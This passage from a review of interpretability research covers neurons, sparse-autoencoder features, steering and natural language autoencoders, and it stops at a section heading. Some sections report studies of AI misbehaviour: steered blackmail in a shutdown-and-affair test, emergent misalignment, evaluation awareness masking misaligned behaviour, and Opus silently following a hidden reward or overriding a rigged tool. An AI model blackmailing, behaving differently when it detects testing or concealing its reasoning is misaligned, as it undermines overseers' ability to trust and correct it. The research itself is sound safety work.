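Other critics object to the essay's scope. According to the news report, Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a top model's internals. Hilton's point is compatible with readable neurons, since someone could understand each neuron without understanding how they work together. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found contrary evidence in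 AlexNet, another old image model, whose neurons gave less complete and less understandable explanations than principal components did. This result shows that readable neurons aren't guaranteed, though Cammarata could attribute it to AlexNet's age.

Linsefors (2026) takes a position between the two sides in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*. Linsefors expects models to compress concepts into overlapping directions in the residual stream, where space is much scarcer, but not in the neurons, because overlap everywhere would cause too much interference. One piece of evidence is that Bushnaq and colleagues' method for splitting up a model's weights found fewer parts in use than the model has MLP neurons. If Linsefors is right, neurons can serve as units for what MLPs compute, but reading the residual stream may still require a learned dictionary.

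### Why learned features scored better in 2025

In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues found that CLT features scored better on interpretability than neurons with their weak activations removed. Shabalin and Piotrowski offer a likely explanation. In their test, a judge sees passages that activate two different units and must decide which unit a further passage belongs to. The neurons of Gemma 3 4B scored about as well as transcoder features when the passages came from the top of each unit's activation range, but noticeably worse when they came from the whole range. The newer studies mostly describe strong activations, so they and the 2025 result can both be right. However, Shabalin and Piotrowski tested per-layer transcoders, so they haven't shown that this explanation accounts for the whole advantage of CLTs.

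Neurons had also done worse in 2025 as a replacement for the full MLPs. Shabalin and Piotrowski found the same at first. When they kept only the strongest activations in each layer, the rebuilt MLP outputs were further from the real ones than a constant guess would be. They then trained a single matrix to correct each layer's output. With this correction, the model's predictions were closer to the original's than with transcoders, although the MLP outputs still matched less well. Some of what transcoders reconstruct evidently has little effect on the model's predictions. But the correction is trained, so this version loses part of the advantage of using the original model.

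In late layers, transcoder features that nearly copy single neurons accounted for over half of all feature activations in typical transcoders. They were also the features most likely to reappear when a transcoder was trained with a new seed. In a dictionary of one million features for one layer of Gemma, only about 22,000 reappeared, close to the layer's 20,480 neurons with the two signs counted separately. These near copies also accounted for nearly all of the transcoder's agreement with how the MLP responds to small changes in its input.

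The copies also affect the model's behavior. Feucht and colleagues had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski found the matching transcoder features, and ablating their contributions cut the model's accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%.

The remaining features can still be useful. Shabalin and Piotrowski searched for units that detect particular two-word phrases and checked whether each unit's strongest example contained the phrase. With transcoder features, it did for 76% of the phrases; with neurons, it did for almost none. A prompt about the Russian word for "red" activated three polysemantic neurons in Gemma, while transcoder features that each combined two to four neurons isolated the colour. Shabalin and Piotrowski consider this preliminary evidence that some neurons really are polysemantic and that a transcoder can separate their meanings,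 but they are unsure whether the model represents such fine-grained concepts as separate units.

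## Steering: what changes when a feature is turned up or down

A feature's label usually describes the text that activates it. To find out what the feature causes, researchers steer it by turning it up or down. Most of the interventions described so far checked one circuit at a time, but steering can also test labels more generally. If a label correctly names what a feature causes, turning the feature up should bring that concept into the output, and turning it down should make the concept rarer.

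### Ways to change a feature

Let x be the activation vector at one token, d the unit vector the feature writes, and f the feature's activation at that token. The usual operations differ in how much of d they add to x. The last three columns show the feature's new strength from a starting strength of 0, 2 or 8.

| Operation | New vector | From 0 | From 2 | From 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 5 | x + 5d | 5 | 7 | 13 |
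| Clamp to 5 | x + (5 − f)d | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Multiply by 3 | x + (3 − 1)f d | 0 | 6 | 24 |
| Ablate | x − f d | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding shifts every token by the same amount, including tokens where the feature was off. Multiplying does not change those tokens, and a negative multiplier reverses the feature where it is active. Clamping to 5 strengthens the feature on two of these tokens and weakens it on the third. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, used addition to avoid such reversals.

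Projection replaces x with x − (x · d)d, which removes everything along d, including what other features contributed. In the three-arrow example, two units of Korean text and one citation gave the point (1.5, 0.87). Subtracting the two Korean units leaves (−0.5, 0.87), which is exactly one citation. Projecting out the Korean direction leaves (0, 0.87), where the citation reading is 0.75 instead of 1, because the citation arrow has a component along the Korean direction.

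Researchers can change the original vector directly, or edit the SAE's activations and pass on the rebuilt vector. The second method adds the SAE's reconstruction error, so a fair baseline is the unedited reconstruction rather than the untouched model.

### The Golden Gate Bridge

In the best-known steering experiment, from May 2024, Templeton and colleagues clamped the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet to ten times its maximum activation, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Anthropic then released a version of Claude with the feature turned up and kept it online for 24 hours.

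According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, the model would tell a user who asked how to spend $10 to drive across the Golden Gate Bridge and pay the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that couldn't wait to cross the bridge on a foggy day. In a blog post also titled *Golden Gate Claude* (2024), the programmer Simon Willison reported that when he asked for names for a pet pelican, the first suggestion was "Golden Gate".

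The label clearly passed this test. But the researchers had picked a vivid feature and raised it far beyond its normal range, and a few conversations can't show what else this affected. The edit changed only one direction, so Anthropic's description of it as a "precise, surgical change" is fair, but it influenced replies to most questions, including those unrelated to bridges.

### Why too much strength ruins the text

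Suppose x has length 100 and the push is at right angles to it. A push of 50 gives a vector of length 112. Later layers rescale the vector to a fixed length before they use it, which reduces the original content to 89% of its former strength. A push of 200 gives a length of 224 and reduces the original content to 45%. The model then relies mostly on the steered concept and has little information left about the prompt, the grammar or the sentence it was writing. Its output is also fed back in as input, so any repetition makes more repetition likely.

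*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) gives an example in which a model continues the opening "She saw a" while a "hair" feature is turned up. At low strength, the model produced text about a woman in black clothes, as it might have even without steering. At the best strength, it produced text about a girl with messy hair in a crowd. At high strength, it kept repeating "hair".

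The same steering strength can have very different effects across models because their activations differ in size. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, measured the average length of the residual stream at the layers they steered. It was about 1,577 in Qwen3-1.7B, 772 in Gemma 2 2B and 35 in Llama 3.1 8B, so a push of 10 is substantial in Llama but trivial in Qwen. *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, an attempt to repeat the bridge demonstration with an open model, reports that the best strength was about half the typical size of a layer's activation and that only a narrow range around it worked.

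Claude 3 Sonnet had a similar limit. In Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), Esin Durmus and colleagues steered 29 features related to social bias and politics, using factors from −20 to 20. For all 29, accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, stayed fairly stable between −5 and 5 and dropped sharply outside that range. Staying inside such a range may not prevent losses in performance elsewhere, since *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) reports substantial losses with a commercial steering tool even when the tool controlled the target behaviour.

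### Effects that the label doesn't mention

Durmus and colleagues then found that, within the safe range, many features had the effects their labels suggested. Raising an anti-abortion feature from −5 to 5 increased anti-abortion answers to multiple-choice questions by 50%, and raising a feature for left-wing ideologies reduced those answers by 47%.

Other effects would have been hard to guess:

- A feature labelled "gender bias awareness" raised the gender bias score by 10%. It raised the age bias score by 13%, although the feature isn't necessarily active in text about age bias.
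- The anti-abortion feature raised anti-immigration answers by 21.6%. A feature that was actually about immigration changed them by only 3.9%.
- A feature for "multiple perspectives and balance" reduced age bias by 17% and disability bias by 7%, with no loss of accuracy on the bias test.

The gender result shows that a label based on the text that activates a feature may not describe what the feature does when turned up. Turning up a feature active in discussions of gender bias could make the model avoid bias or dwell on gender, and the activating text would be the same in both cases.

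These numbers are somewhat noisy because Durmus and colleagues estimated each answer's probability from ten samples. They also steered the whole prompt, including the question, so a feature may have changed how Claude processed the question as well as how it answered.

### Input features and output features

The mismatch depends partly on where the feature is in the model. An early-layer feature's effects pass through most of the network before reaching the output, and the feature may serve to detect something that later layers use. A late-layer feature can influence little besides the next token.

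Arad and colleagues measured the two roles separately in Gemma 2, in models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. For each feature, they listed the 20 tokens that its writing direction promotes most. The input score is the share of the feature's strongest activating tokens that are on this list. For the output score, they steered the feature hard on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and looked at whichever listed token then ranked highest:

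output score ≈ (1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability

If a listed token becomes the top prediction with a probability of 0.8, the output score is about 0.8. The layer-22 "hair" feature had an output score of 0.81 and an input score of 0. A layer-8 feature for the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Steering it never produced text about the concept of "primary", and at high strength the model repeated "school", as if the previous word had been "primary".

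In a sample of 100 features from every layer, those in the first half of the network tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Features in between scored low on both, which may mean they do intermediate work that neither score measures.

A few features scored high on both. Steering these apparently made the model continue from the concept instead of expressing it. For example, steering a "contact" feature produced text full of "lenses", much as "primary" had led to "school".

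Arad and colleagues then steered only features with high output scores. Generated texts of up to 20 tokens contained on average 0.5–0.6 tokens from the feature's list without any filter, and 1.1–1.4 when the feature's output score was at least 0.9. Randomly selecting the same number of features brought no significant improvement. But the filter and the success measure both count tokens from the same list, so we should expect some agreement between them.

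AxBench provides a better check. In this benchmark, a language model rates steered text on how well it expresses the concept, how fluent it is and how well it follows instructions. Out of a maximum of 2, filtering raised the score from 0.29 to 0.55 on one layer of the 9-billion-parameter model, a factor of 1.9, and from 0.39 to 0.47 on a later layer, a factor of 1.2. The headline gain of two to three times is larger because it compares the filtered scores with the lower ones that AxBench's developers had reported for SAEs, rather than with Arad and colleagues' own unfiltered results.

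### Whether readable features steer better

Features with clearer labels might also be more useful for steering. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three models and compared each SAE's average label score with how well its features steered. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.30. Ignoring ties, this means that if you pick two of the SAEs at random, the one with the higher label score also steers better about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

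Wang and colleagues also tried choosing features by how much amplifying them changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. This improved steering by 53% on average over choosing by output score. Among the chosen features, the link between label scores and steering disappeared. However, they tested several groups of features for each SAE and kept the best, which probably accounts for some of the gain.

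Choosing features by correlation has the same weakness as choosing them by label. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found, across several tasks and steering methods, that the features whose activations correlate most strongly with a behaviour are often not the ones that control it best.

AI agents run into this problem too. In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) asked ten agents to find the best feature for each of 20 concepts, such as Portuguese text or tax filing, in a dictionary of 131,072 features for Gemma 2 9B. The best agent scored 92.9 at picking features that are active on the concept and inactive on similar text, compared with 98.9 for features selected by humans. The best agent scored 31.5 on steering, compared with 57.8 for the human-selected features. The steering score measures the gain over both unsteered text and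 a random push of equal size.

The agents could look up activations but could not test steering, so they had to choose features using the same kind of evidence that labels are based on. The human-selected features had an advantage because some came from public steering presets. The gap between the two sets is therefore a better measure of how poorly activations predict the effects of steering than of the agents' research ability.

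### Two features for "green"

In *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior*, Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) looked for better evidence of whether a feature will steer a model's behavior by examining the features it feeds into. They describe the results, which Anthropic published in May, as preliminary.

In their example, the question "What is the color of grass?" activates several features for green in a cross-layer transcoder. Suppressing one of them, Feature B, changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing another, Feature A, changed nothing. Yet the two features look interchangeable. Both are active on the same word of the prompt, sit in similar middle layers, promote words for green, and are activated most by computer code about the colour.

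Feature A's strongest downstream connections are to features for hex colour codes, the strings of digits and letters that specify colours on web pages, while Feature B's are to features for naming colours in several languages, including one that promotes the word "green". Connections are ranked by TWERA, which adjusts link weights for how often features are active together.

This suggested a question where Feature A should matter. When Goel and colleagues asked for the hex value of green and suppressed Feature A, the answer changed from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue). This is a good test because they used the connections to predict a new result, not just to explain one they already had. They don't report suppressing Feature B on the hex question, which would show whether the two features have separate roles or B is involved in both.

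A test using a question about the colour of a sapphire had a similar result. Three features seemed to be about blue, but their connections suggested that one was about colours in general and another about the red-green-blue system that screens use. Only the third led to naming the colour blue, and only suppressing that one changed the answer, from "blue" to "red".

To see whether the connections help more generally, the researchers collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, exactly one feature changed the answer to a given prompt when they steered it negatively. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group from most to least likely to be that one. The score is

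(position of the right feature − 1) / (number of features − 1)

so 0 means that the right feature always came first, and random ranking would average 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Average score |
|---|---|
| Text that activates it most | 0.457 |
| Activating text and promoted tokens | 0.446 |
| Activating text and downstream connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

With the usual information, Opus did only slightly better than chance. Adding the connections improved its score from 0.446 to 0.355 (lower is better). In a group of four, that would move the right feature from an average position of 2.3 to 2.1, so most of the error remained. The researchers chose groups of features that looked alike, which makes the usual descriptions appear less useful than they would be on a random sample. Opus ranked each group several times with the features in different orders, but there were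 only ten groups.

The method also helped with a safety test in which an AI assistant learns that it will soon be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. Claude Haiku 4.5 generally recognises the scenario as a test and refuses to take part. Goel and colleagues found several features related to desperation that activated on similar text and promoted similar tokens. Only one had connections that suggested acting on desperation, while the others connected to features about discussing it. Turning up that one feature made Haiku resort to blackmail, but turning up the others did not.

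### The same feature at different strengths

A feature that steers as expected at one strength may have a different effect at another. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen argue that a single steering test covers only one combination of strength and intervention, where the intervention can be the feature alone, several features together, or random directions of the same size.

One feature in Qwen3-1.7B was active when the model gave disclaimers such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". They steered it at five strengths while asking eight questions about the model's identity, with 96 answers at each strength:

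| Strength | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3% | 73% | 88% | 34% | 0% |

Turning the feature up to +500 made the model adopt the voice of a philosopher deep in contemplation, whereas disclaimers should have stayed common if the label described the feature's effect. Most of these answers soon began repeating phrases, and only 12 of the 96 passed a check for repetition and varied vocabulary, compared with 89 without steering.

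Gemma 2 2B gave a cleaner example. Pushing a disclaimer feature to −200 cut the share of answers with disclaimers from 97% to 61% and raised the share written as "we" from 6% to 100%. About 89% of the answers passed the repetition check. There were only 36 answers per strength. A search through 50 features in Qwen found no other convincing case of a feature that switches between two coherent effects, so nobody knows how common this is.

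Other steering results may also contain repetition, because the usual automatic checks can miss it. These checks flag very short outputs and words repeated many times in a row. At some settings they flagged no failures, even though the steered text had only a third of its normal variety of words.

### Features that cover for one another

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also suppressed the Qwen features for philosophy of mind, self-disclaimers and wonder together. At −500, suppressing any one of them left recipes and car-repair instructions intact. Suppressing all three produced a soup recipe with the right layout but meaningless codes in place of ingredients.

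Three pushes are bigger than one, so the fair comparison is with single pushes that distort the residual stream by about the same amount:

| Change | Outputs with meaningless codes |
|---|---|
| Three features at −500 | 7 of 72 |
| Philosophy feature alone at −1000 | 1 of 90 |
| Random directions at −1000 | 6 of 2,400 |

Steering five other sets of three features, matched to the original set in size and overlap, never produced the codes in 360 outputs, although it often damaged the text in other ways. So steering hard in just any direction isn't enough to produce the codes. The features may partly substitute for one another.

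The evidence for this substitution is weaker in Llama 3.1 8B. At −10, suppressing three features ruined 21% of outputs on unrelated tasks, and suppressing one ruined none. But when Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen made the single push as large as the combined one, it ruined 12.5%. With 24 outputs in each group, the difference between 12.5% and 21% could easily be chance. Random pushes of that size ruined none of 120 outputs. The difference between features and random directions therefore held up in all three models, but the difference between one feature and three did not.

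### Whether an effect is the same in every context

Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, asked whether a feature changes the output in the same way wherever it is active. Using three SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, they ablated each feature in up to 64 contexts and recorded the vector of logit changes in each. If a feature has one fixed effect, its vectors should all point in nearly the same direction.

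They expected the answer to depend on the feature's role. "Value-like" features carry a fact, such as which country a city is in. "Pointer-like" features support an operation, such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt. The table shows how many features had a single stable direction of effect.

| Kind of feature | SAE | Features tested | One stable direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-like | All three | 239 | 3 |
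| Value-like | ReLU | 7,715 | 5 |
| Value-like | TopK | 1,167 | 14 |
| Value-like | Matryoshka | 1,750 | 6 |

The pointer-like result makes sense because a feature that helps copy whatever word comes next has to make "apple" more likely in one prompt and "car" more likely in another. Such features can still matter a great deal. On one task that involved matching words to labels given in the prompt, ablating nine of them together cut Gemma's accuracy from 100% to 18%, while ablating other, equally active features left it at 94% on average.

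More surprisingly, features for facts were almost as inconsistent, although the effects of 14–36% of them stayed within a few directions. But the test is strict because it compares changes across the whole vocabulary. Suppose a feature always lowers the logit for "France" by the same amount but also changes different other logits in each context. If the shared part of the change has length 1 and the rest has length 2, at right angles from one context to the next, the average cosine similarity is only 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2. Hoang and colleagues would not count this feature as stable, even though it would reliably do what a user wanted, with varying side effects.

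### Predicting side effects in advance

If side effects vary so much between features, it would help to know which features to avoid before steering. Duan tried to predict this for 300 features in each of four models by adding each feature's direction at the last token of a range of texts and measuring stability and collateral. Stability is how closely the logit change on each text aligns with the feature's average logit change, ignoring sign. Collateral is the number of features in a later layer that change noticeably, relative to the size of the logit change.

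The predictions used only properties that can be calculated without steering, including how crowded a feature's direction is by similar ones, how often the feature is active alongside others, and how strongly it writes to the logits. Duan trained a simple model on some features, used it to pick the cleanest- and messiest-looking of the rest, and steered both groups (25–32 features each) on new text. An asterisk marks differences that were statistically significant before correcting for multiple tests.

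| Model | Stability, clean vs messy | Collateral, clean vs messy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.61 vs 0.54* | 3.49 vs 4.01* |
| Pythia 70M | 0.88 vs 0.80* | 0.68 vs 0.71 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.17 vs 0.21 | 0.43 vs 0.45* |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.22 vs 0.21 | 0.21 vs 0.28* |

Prediction helped in every model, but only GPT-2 improved on both measures, and the gain in Gemma was tiny. The best predictor of collateral was crowding in GPT-2 but the strength of a feature's direct effect on the logits in Llama. Anyone using the method on a new model would first have to steer a few hundred features to learn which properties predict collateral there.

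The low stability in Gemma and Llama, even for features that looked clean, fits with Hoang and colleagues' finding that effects vary by context. Duan's main tests used a single steering strength. In GPT-2, doubling that strength weakened the advantage on collateral effects but not on stability, so a feature that looks clean under weak steering may not stay clean when steering is strong enough to change the text.

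An older method, described in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2024), uses an SAE to measure which features change in the text a steered model writes. It then uses these measurements to construct a steering direction designed to change the target feature and as few others as possible. This direction may differ from the feature's decoder direction in the SAE.

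### From what a direction can do to what the model does

If turning a feature up reliably changes the output, and adding random vectors of the same size doesn't, then the feature's direction can cause that change in that model, at that strength and on that kind of prompt. This doesn't show that the model ordinarily produces the behaviour this way.

Haiku normally refuses to commit blackmail in the test scenario, but steering the desperation feature made it do so. If the model committed blackmail in another run without steering, the cause might be this feature or something else, such as a tendency to play along with a story. To find out, researchers would have to collect such runs, check whether the feature is active in them, ablate it and see whether the blackmail stops.

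The grass experiment comes closer to testing ordinary behaviour, because Feature B was already active and suppressing it removed the answer the model would otherwise have given. But Goel and colleagues used a negative multiplier, which could push the model away from "green" instead of only removing the feature's contribution to that answer. Setting the feature to zero would be a fairer test. If that changed the answer, and setting other equally active features to zero didn't, it would show that the model's usual answer depends on Feature B.

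## How learned features compare with simpler tools

A feature can have an accurate label and a real effect on the output and still not be worth using if a simpler method works as well. Someone who wants a model to write about baseball can ask it to, and someone who wants to detect harmful requests can train a classifier on labelled examples. Comparing features with such methods also tests the dictionary. If its directions are the ones the model uses, they should work about as well for steering and detection as directions computed from a small set of examples.

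### Steering on AxBench

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, made this comparison on the chat-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each of four layers, they took 500 concepts from the automated labels of SAE features. GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 training texts containing each concept, and Gemma's ordinary answers served as 72 texts without it. The simplest competitor, difference-in-means, needs only these examples:

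direction = average activation with the concept − average activation without it

To test steering, Wu and colleagues had Gemma answer ordinary instructions while they pushed its activations along a direction. A judge rated each answer on concept, instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero on any of them gives zero. They tried 14 steering strengths for each concept, chose the best one on five instructions and tested it on five others.

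Detection was measured by AUROC, the probability that a method gives a higher score to a text with the concept than to one without it. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

| Method | Steering (0–2) | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA (training a small addition to the weights) | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained for both tasks) | 0.543 | 0.938 |
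| Difference-in-means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature chosen with the labelled texts | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Word counts | – | 0.914 |

Using the labelled texts to choose the SAE feature removed most of its disadvantage in detection but didn't improve steering. The linear probe was one of the best detectors but steered worse than the SAE, so the gap between detecting a concept and producing it isn't unique to SAEs. The detection test was fairly easy, since counting words scored 0.914.

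Difference-in-means beat the SAE in 59% of direct comparisons, counting ties as half a win, so it often did no better than the SAE. Prompting won by much more, but it relies on the model following instructions, which Gemma had learned to do in chat training.

Wu and colleagues attribute part of the SAEs' poor result to the labels. The automated labels tend to describe single words and miss more abstract concepts. Steering a mislabelled feature is bound to fail if the judge looks for the concept in the label. The SAEs for the smaller Gemma were also trained on the base model, not the chat version that the benchmark steers.

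### Better labels for the same kind of feature

Arad and colleagues had raised the SAEs' AxBench scores by discarding features with little direct effect on the output. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, also replaced the features' labels. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions with topics such as "baseball". If a feature was active on more than a certain share of a post's tokens, they counted it as predicting the tag. They scored every pairing of feature and tag, penalising false alarms as if only one post in a thousand had the tag. They then dropped rare tags, along with features that had very low output scores, and kept the 50 best pairs.

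On several forums, steering Gemma 2 9B with these features scored about the same as AxBench's LoRA figure and far above the SAE scores that Wu and colleagues reported, though prompting still scored higher. Dropping the output-score filter made only a modest difference, so features chosen only for what activates them often caused the concept to appear. Jørgensen and Hansen tuned their method on a later layer, and it also worked at layer 17, which they had held out.

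However, the comparison with LoRA is uneven. Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's score from AxBench, where it was scored on expressing the old labels, and didn't rerun it on the Stack Exchange tags. The tags seem to be easier, because prompting also scored higher on them. They also kept the pairs that fit best out of 131,072 features, whereas AxBench fixes the concept first and then tests how well each method produces it. Someone who needs a particular concept may not find it among the 50.

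The paper also attributes the improvement to AxBench's use of one steering strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues describe choosing a strength for each concept. Its subtitle claims that SAEs can outperform simple baselines, and justifying that claim would require running difference-in-means and LoRA on the same tags.

The result is more convincing as evidence about labels. The gap between features and prompting mostly closed on the rating for expressing the concept, the only one of the three ratings that depends on the label. The selected features also steered better than random ones when both kept their old labels. Jørgensen and Hansen still see little practical use for this kind of steering, which they call "controlled damage" to the model.

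### Detecting a known concept

Poor feature labels can't explain every bad result in detection, because researchers can ignore them and choose features using labelled data instead. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) did this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, training probes on SAE features and on raw activations for 113 classification datasets. They concentrated on difficult conditions: few examples, classes of very unequal size, mislabelled training data, and test data that differed from the training data. A probe limited to a few meaningful features should have an advantage under these conditions, because it is less able to fit chance patterns in the training set.

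SAE probes performed best on some datasets, but any method will do so given enough datasets and methods. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore tested whether adding SAE probes to a set of simpler methods, such as logistic regression on the raw activations, improved results when they chose the most promising method for each dataset using held-out training data. They found no consistent gain. SAE features also looked useful for spotting mislabelled data and misleading correlations, but simpler methods did about as well.

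Google DeepMind's interpretability team published similar results in March 2025, on detecting harmful intent in users' requests. A linear probe on the residual stream was nearly perfect, even on kinds of request absent from its training data. A single SAE feature couldn't fit the training set, and a probe using about 20 features fit it but did distinctly worse than the residual-stream probe on the new kinds of request. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

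The team also trained ordinary probes on the SAE's rebuilt vectors, and these generalised worse than probes on the original vectors. This suggests that the SAE had discarded some of the information about harmful intent, so no choice of features could recover it. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) reports that the team had expected an interpretable classifier to generalise better.

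Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) accept these results but argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* that the results apply only to known concepts. Every test above gives the simpler methods labelled examples of the concept, which nobody can collect before knowing what to look for.

### Auditing for something nobody specified

Emergent misalignment is a good example of an unknown concept. Researchers had found that training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. To find the cause, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used an SAE to compare GPT-4o's activations before and after such training, and looked for the features whose activity had increased most (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025).

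Many features change when a model is trained, and most of the changes could be by-products, so the OpenAI team used steering to narrow the list. Turning up one feature in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and turning it down in the retrained models made such answers rarer. The team called it the "toxic persona" feature because the texts that activate it most include quotations from morally questionable characters. The second result is more informative because the retrained models gave misaligned answers without steering. A difference-in-means vector might have suppressed the behaviour too, but it wouldn't have suggested that a character type was involved.

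Anthropic has used features to audit models before release. When it tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the rate of misaligned behaviour on its existing tests had fallen to 0%. The model had also become much better at recognising tests, which could explain the drop. According to Anthropic's system card, the features that grew most during the later stages of training included some for fake or suspicious content, which pointed to the same explanation.

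According to Google DeepMind, Anthropic's researchers tested this suspicion by steering. They subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness, and misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to about 8%. So the 0% had depended at least partly on Sonnet recognising the tests. But steering could also make the model behave worse simply by disrupting it, and Google DeepMind calls ruling out such side effects a core difficulty of this kind of work.

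The best steering direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, not from an SAE. Features helped show what had changed, and the steering then used a simpler method.

### Agents that search for features

If dictionaries are mainly useful for exploration, AI agents could do much of the exploring. The benchmark by Tan and colleagues measured how well agents could find the best feature for a given concept as of mid-2026. An agent writes up to 64 texts at a time, sees which features they activate, revises its texts and then submits one feature. For the concept "Portuguese", useful texts include English passages about Portuguese, because a feature for the language itself should not activate on them.

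The agents' features detected concepts almost as well as the features people had chosen, but were much worse at steering. Another score compares how strongly the agent's feature responds with how strongly the human choice does. Claude Opus 5 scored highest, at 75, where 100 would be a tie. On a single task, a score of 75 would mean that the agent's feature ranked fifth among all active features where the human choice ranked third.

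Kimi K3 had the highest overall score, 65.8, against 85.6 for the human-chosen features. The agents usually designed sensible comparisons but often misread the measurements, and they had trouble separating a topic from its format, such as tax filing from the layout of a form. More capable models tended to score higher (a rank correlation of 0.80), so newer models will probably do better. But the agents were told which concept to look for, so a high score shows only that an agent can find a feature for a known concept such as tax filing, which is easier than noticing that a model has a hidden aim.

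### Translating activations into text

Even after a successful search, someone has to interpret a list of features. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) says that the outputs of SAEs and attribution graphs "don't speak for themselves". A natural language autoencoder (NLA) produces a few paragraphs of text instead of a list.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two copies of the model under study. The first receives an activation vector in place of a word and writes a description. The second reads only the description and tries to rebuild the vector. Training rewards the first copy for descriptions from which the second can rebuild the vector accurately:

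loss = ‖x − rebuilt from text(x)‖²

This loss doesn't require readable text, so the researchers trained both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5 and then discouraged large departures from that style. The finished NLAs explained 60–80% of the variance in the activations. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered that share only slightly, so the copies don't seem to rely on a hidden code.

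A description can state relations that a list of features leaves the reader to infer. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. Well before the reply began, the NLA descriptions repeatedly mentioned a user whose first language was really Russian. This led the researchers to look for and find training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. These examples are strong evidence for the descriptions because the training data are independent of the NLA.

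In another case, researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Opus reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The NLA descriptions quickly suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool. An attribution graph supported this hypothesis and showed the pathway. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was already active on the original problem, and it outweighed a feature for numbers ending in 92 on the tool's output.

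NLAs can also be used to steer a model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus a prompt that asked for an odd number but contained a formula rewarding even ones. Opus nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description, rebuilt vectors from the original and edited descriptions, and added the difference to Opus's activations at one token. This produced odd answers more often than adding a random vector did. The edit didn't mention odd numbers, so it probably worked by changing how Opus represented the reward. A similar edit for the "rabbit" couplet, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", worked only about half the time.

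### False details and missing causes

NLA descriptions contain many false statements. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a particular chronicle that the passage never mentions. The rate of such errors stayed roughly constant during training. Claims about the general theme were right more often than specific details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were right more often than those that didn't. Researchers can check these claims against the passage, but they have no such check for claims about what the model believes.

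Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is difficult to measure. In a test that gives Opus 4.6 an opportunity for blackmail, its written reasoning never mentioned being tested, yet an NLA description included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". To see whether such descriptions are meaningful, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took descriptions of 50 tokens from each conversation and flagged the conversation if any of them indicated awareness. If each description had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, this rule would flag about 40% of conversations by mistake. It flagged only two of 50 ordinary coding sessions. It flagged test conversations more often, but less so after the researchers made the tests more realistic.

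However, both flagged coding sessions were about designing evaluations, so an NLA may detect that a text concerns tests even when the model doesn't believe it is being tested. The measurements show that NLAs detect something related to evaluation awareness, but not that each description is a reliable report of it.

Šekrst and Geld raise the more basic objection that a description can correctly identify what an activation represents without showing how the model computed it or what later layers do with it. With a feature, researchers can calculate both, at least within the replacement model. The forum post *the pragmatic interpretability trap* adds that nobody can tell which part of the activation led to which part of the description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' experiments partly answer Šekrst and Geld's objection by showing that some edited descriptions have the predicted effects, but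 they don't reveal the steps between the edit and its effect.

### The Jacobian lens

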